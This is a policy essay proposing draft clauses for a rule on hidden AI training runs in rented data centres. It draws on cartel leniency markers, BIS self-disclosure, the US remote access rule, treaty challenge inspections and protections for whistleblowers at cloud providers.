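Under British law, a bank in this position can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead with a suspicious payment. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank may proceed. A refusal freezes the payment for 31 days, and a court can extend the freeze.

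The draft reverses the British default. If a busy authority doesn't answer a report, the job stops, because the developer can copy a finished model and the authority may never recover it. An official's delay could therefore interrupt an honest run. At the October 2026 index price, the rent for the reference run is about $9.5 million a day, so the state should reimburse the customer if it had made a valid declaration. The authority may sometimes prefer to let a job continue while it looks for other providers or the real customer. It should set an end date each time, or the hidden run may finish during the investigation.

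### Leniency for providers that took part

A provider that helped hide the run also has a duty to report it under Clause 2. American companies can't refuse by invoking the right against self-incrimination, which belongs to individuals. A company facing a heavy penalty may still keep quiet and hope not to be caught, and leniency is meant to persuade it to report.

> **Clause 5.** The first party to report its own part in an undeclared run pays no penalty for it. A run counts as one offence, however many accounts and providers it involves. A party can reserve first place by identifying itself and the customer, and then has 14 days to supply its evidence.

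The place in the queue is called a marker. At the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, a company's lawyer can get one by reporting some sign of a criminal cartel, naming the client and the industry, and describing the conduct in general terms. The company then has time to investigate, commonly 30 days at first. Without markers, a company would have to finish its investigation before confessing, and a rival that investigated less carefully could confess first. The European Commission also grants markers to companies seeking immunity, but decides case by case.

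If a marker requires almost no information, a company may reserve a place and use the time to see whether anyone else is talking. If the authority demands too much at the start, nobody can act quickly. Naming the customer is a reasonable minimum for computing, because the authority can then look up that customer's declarations the same day.

Treating the whole run as one offence makes providers race to report first. If ten providers knowingly shared a run and the law treated each contract separately, all ten could expect immunity, and none would need to hurry. The US gives immunity to only one company per cartel. The EU also cuts the fines of later applicants that bring significant new evidence, by 30% to 50% for the first of them, 20% to 30% for the second and up to 20% for the rest. These reductions weaken the incentive to report first, but they help investigators who still lack proof.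 They seem most useful when a run is split across providers and each holds different records.

> **Clause 6.** To keep immunity, a party must have reported promptly after its board or lawyers learned of the run, must give the authority all its evidence, and must repay what it earned from the run after that date. A developer must also surrender the model. A party that coerced another into taking part cannot have immunity.

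Both cartel programmes demand full and continuing cooperation. A European applicant must also stop taking part, unless the Commission wants it to continue so that the other members don't suspect an inspection. Since April 2022 the American programme has also required companies to report promptly, generally counting from when the board or the company's lawyers first hear of the conduct. Without a requirement to report promptly, a provider could collect most of the rent and confess in the last week.

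Managers may delay this clock by keeping the lawyers uninformed. The authority should treat any deliberate attempt to do so as wilful blindness and start the clock on the day of the attempt. Having to repay the rent makes confessing more expensive, but a provider that kept the rent and escaped the penalty would profit from the crime.

The American cartel programme denies immunity to a company that coerced others or was clearly the cartel's leader or originator. The EU denies it only to companies that coerced others, and even they can apply for a reduced fine. The American rule would work badly here because the developer nearly always originates the run, and excluding it would remove the provider's most obvious rival in the race to confess.

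But a developer that could train in secret, confess and keep the model could use the rule simply to declare late. Making it surrender the model removes most of the benefit, although inspectors can't be certain that no copy remains. Excluding a provider whose salesperson suggested splitting the order would punish active help, but it would also discourage the firm with the best evidence from coming forward. Offering that provider a large reduction in its penalty, with no chance of full immunity, is probably the better compromise.

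### Lower penalties for a firm's own breaches

> **Clause 7.** A provider that discloses its own failure to make the checks or reports this rule requires pays no more than half the usual penalty. A provider that decides not to disclose a serious failure pays a higher penalty. Giving information about another firm's undeclared run counts in a provider's favour in any later case.

Careless providers need a way to report mistakes that are not crimes. BIS has such a process for export violations. A company sends a first notice soon after discovering the violation and generally has 180 days to submit a full account. Under the penalty guidelines, disclosure halves the starting figure for the fine, so a serious case begins at up to half the legal maximum. BIS gives this reduction only if the notice arrives before the government has learned substantially the same facts from another source and has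 begun to investigate.

BIS's enforcement chief wrote in an April 2023 memo that a company can expect a higher penalty if it discovers a significant violation and deliberately doesn't disclose it. If BIS later brings a case against a company, even an unrelated one, the company can also earn credit for having reported somebody else's violation. This credit would be particularly useful in cloud computing, because a provider that loses a suspicious customer can often guess which competitor took the order.

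Disclosure to BIS does not protect a company from prosecution, so a company seeking that protection has to approach the Justice Department's National Security Division separately. Under the division's March 2024 policy, a company that comes forward voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can normally expect no prosecution and no fine. It can lose that expectation if senior managers took part in the offence or tried to conceal it.

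The first company to benefit was MilliporeSigma, a supplier of laboratory chemicals, in May 2024. One of its salespeople had helped a customer pose as a university laboratory in Florida to buy products, which the customer then sent to China. The company contacted the division within a week of hiring outside lawyers to investigate, long before it had the whole story. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the company. The salesperson and the customer pleaded guilty.

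The scheme resembles a shell account with help from inside the provider, and the case shows that early disclosure can work. But MilliporeSigma's managers had not taken part, which made the decision easy for prosecutors. A cloud provider whose executives knew about a hidden run could not count on the same treatment and would need the firmer promise in Clause 5.

### The remote access rule as a live test

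BIS is now giving real companies a similar choice. Under the remote access rule, data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese and other covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence or, BIS says, "face future export restrictions".

BIS also maintains that some of the past service was unlawful. According to WilmerHale, it reads an existing rule as covering chips exported for a data centre where a covered company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. BIS says that companies in breach "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". On this reading, the prohibition dates from 2023 (National Law Review, 2026).

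Applying for a licence may amount to a confession, depending on the customer's past share of the operator's chips. An operator whose Chinese tenant used 30% of its chips admits nothing unlawful by applying, even on BIS's reading. If the tenant used 60%, the application gives BIS the customer's name and a description of a service that BIS considers a violation. It also exposes whoever sold the chips, since the older rule concerns the export. The seller and the operator can each incriminate the other, and BIS gives credit only for a disclosure that arrives before it has the facts and has opened an inquiry, so it may have unintentionally given each of them a reason to disclose first.

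A licence application doesn't count as a disclosure, because it asks permission for future service, goes to a different office and earns no penalty reduction for past violations. An operator that thinks it may have broken the older rule would be wise to send the enforcement office its first notice before applying, or on the same day. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't say which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift, so an operator can't tell exactly what it would be asking permission for.

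Operators have a serious argument that they broke no rule. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing that export controls did not previously bar providing remote access. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill to extend the controls to remote access, told Congress that the existing controls did not cover it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". BIS can reply that its October 2023 rule covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company, wherever they went. A firm that voluntarily discloses may seem to accept that interpretation before any court has ruled on it.

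The timetable is also tight. Operators must have the licence by the deadline, not merely have applied, and the normal procedure gives the government up to 90 days to decide. Comments on the rule close on 19 January, which leaves BIS four weeks to respond before the deadline. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so an operator negotiating with BIS may wonder whether BIS will have the final say.

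The first public reactions came from Chinese companies concerned about losing foreign computing capacity. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reports that Alibaba was still assessing the effect on its plans for data centres abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule would probably delay training of its next models. By early December 2026 no data-centre operator appears to have said publicly that it had applied for a licence or disclosed past service. This is weak evidence of what operators have done, since BIS keeps applications and disclosures confidential. The law firm Holland & Knight tells companies to prepare for possible enforcement inquiries. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, suggests raising concerns directly or through trade associations. Going through an association would let an operator complain without describing its own customers.

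An operator that wants to hide its past conduct would find it easier to cut its covered customers' computing below the rule's threshold before February than to apply or disclose. BIS would get the restraint it wants but would learn little about what those customers trained. This matters because rented chips abroad could make up about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported by Hürriyet Daily News.

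A rule on training runs should separate the past from the future more cleanly.

> **Clause 8.** A provider pays no penalty for a run it hosted before this rule took effect if it reports the run within 90 days of that date. If a provider asks permission to continue a run, the authority must answer within 30 days.

An amnesty gives up penalties the state might have won in court, and it rewards firms that exploited a gap in the law. In return, the authority gets a list of earlier runs while the records still exist. The amnesty needs a fixed end date, because providers will wait to report if governments keep extending it.

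### Who should receive the report

The obvious recipient of a provider's report is the government of the country where the chips are, because it can enter the building, cut the power and prosecute the provider. But if that government is protecting the run, the report warns the people the rule is meant to catch. Reporting to the developer's home state carries the same risk if that state wants the model, and a rival state may use the report for espionage or propaganda.

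Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, illustrates an alternative with an agreement between the United States and China that would require states to declare training runs above a set size. National law would require laboratories and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly controlled secretariat would check narrowly defined reports against lists of chips. Daley offers the example to show the difficulties, not as a design to adopt, and notes that a real agreement would also need the cooperation of other states that host chips.

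His main worry is that the information that proves compliance also reveals secrets. Repeated reports on chip use could show how quickly a country can gather computing power, or how often a laboratory runs experiments. He proposes designing the channels so that they carry little beyond the facts needed to judge compliance, and so that the inspected side can check what the secretariat kept. The secretariat would not need the code, so a first notice under Clause 2 could follow this principle by giving only the site, the number of chips, the dates, the customer's name and the reason for suspicion.

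> **Clause 9.** A provider must send each report to its national authority and to the secretariat at the same time. The secretariat's time stamp determines which provider reported first. Every member state must permit these reports in advance and honour the immunity they earn.

Sending the report to the national office and the secretariat at the same time prevents the office from burying it or warning the customer before the secretariat knows. Advance permission removes the obstacle that China's Data Security Law would otherwise pose to a provider. The secretariat alone can't grant immunity from national prosecutors, so each country's law has to include the promise. These rules wouldn't protect a provider whose government broke its word, but they would make the breach visible to the other states, which could then offer the firm or its owners refuge or protect its assets abroad.

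The secretariat also needs a way to act. Article X of the draft treaty published alongside *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two MIRI researchers, would let an international agency carry out challenge inspections when it has credible information. The host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the request, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. An operator cannot remove 145,000 chips in a day, but it can delete its logs, which is one reason for the provider to preserve and send records early.

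The draft has other weaknesses when the host is complicit. A majority of the agency's Executive Council must approve each inspection, and the inspected state must approve the inspectors. Each country also faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit. A run split between ten providers in one country, each using a single site, would use half of that allowance. One suspected run should count as one inspection, however many sites it occupies.

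Speed matters more than secrecy once the report arrives. Daley notes that a system that detects a run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives information but no warning.

### Protecting the provider's employees

If the provider and its government both want the run to continue, an employee may be the only person willing to report it. Baker and colleagues think the effect of whistleblower programmes is uncertain because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

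*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gives some idea of what such a person would face. It covers 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. At least 90% worked for the organisation they reported. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 43% to 57% damaged their careers. Four received death threats, and three of those four worked for private companies.

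Moral motives appeared in at least 87% of the cases and financial motives in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. Beri and Baker recommend rewards of 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, legal protection, anonymous reporting and advice for people who are unsure what they have seen. They acknowledge that the sample is small and biased towards famous cases. It includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how many others stayed silent or whether better protection would have led them to report.

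Two of the findings are awkward for a rule about training runs. At least 67% of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That was fairly quick for schemes that typically lasted about three years, but a 100-day training run would be over in that time. Half of the whistleblowers also reported inside their own organisation first, though more than 80% had gone to an outsider by their last report. If a cloud provider's managers are complicit, an internal report may only alert them.

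> **Clause 10.** Anyone who works for a provider, or supplies it, may report directly and anonymously to the secretariat. Contract terms that forbid this are void, and states must offer refuge to people in danger. An employee who took part in an undeclared run and reports it before the authority knows of it is immune from prosecution. The secretariat pays a reward from any penalties that result from the report.

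Much of this clause follows *Article X*, which covers employees, contractors, public officials and suppliers who report in good faith, as well as family members at risk. It forbids dismissal, harassment, prosecution and visa cancellation in retaliation, cancels non-disclosure agreements that would prevent a report, and promises asylum, travel documents and help with leaving the country. It treats mistreating a whistleblower as a breach of the treaty, which matters when the state is responsible. The article refers to individuals, so it's doubtful that a cloud company could claim protection as a "supplier". Clauses 3 and 5 cover the company instead.

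*Article X* has no provision for employees who report an offence they committed. That would be a serious omission in practice, because 20% to 33% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were complicit in what they exposed. The engineer who linked the accounts may be the best witness, but would be foolish to speak without immunity. The American cartel programme deals with this partly by extending a company's immunity to employees who admit their part and cooperate, provided the company confessed before an investigation began. Clause 10 gives employees a separate route to immunity that doesn't depend on their employer's decision to confess.

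A reward of 10% to 30% of a $300 million penalty would be $30 million to $90 million, which is enough to change a life but also to attract made-up reports. A larger problem is that a provider with immunity pays no penalty, so an employee whose warning pushed the company to confess would receive nothing. The reward should therefore be a share of whatever the developer and the other firms pay, with a fixed sum if the authority collects nothing.

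If an employee reports internally first and then goes to the US Securities and Exchange Commission within 120 days, the SEC treats the date of the internal report as the date of the tip. For training runs, ten days would be long enough. The employee could then give the compliance department a chance to act without losing the reward, and the department would know it had little time.

Anonymity may not do much to protect an employee who reports a provider when only three people there knew the customer's real name. Inspectors can help by visiting several of the provider's sites at once, or by making the visit look routine. The employee should not have to copy files, since that is the easiest way to get caught. The site and the dates may be enough for a first inspection, and inspectors can collect the records themselves.

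Existing laws would leave many of these people unprotected. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at frontier developers, but not an engineer at a firm that only rents out the chips.
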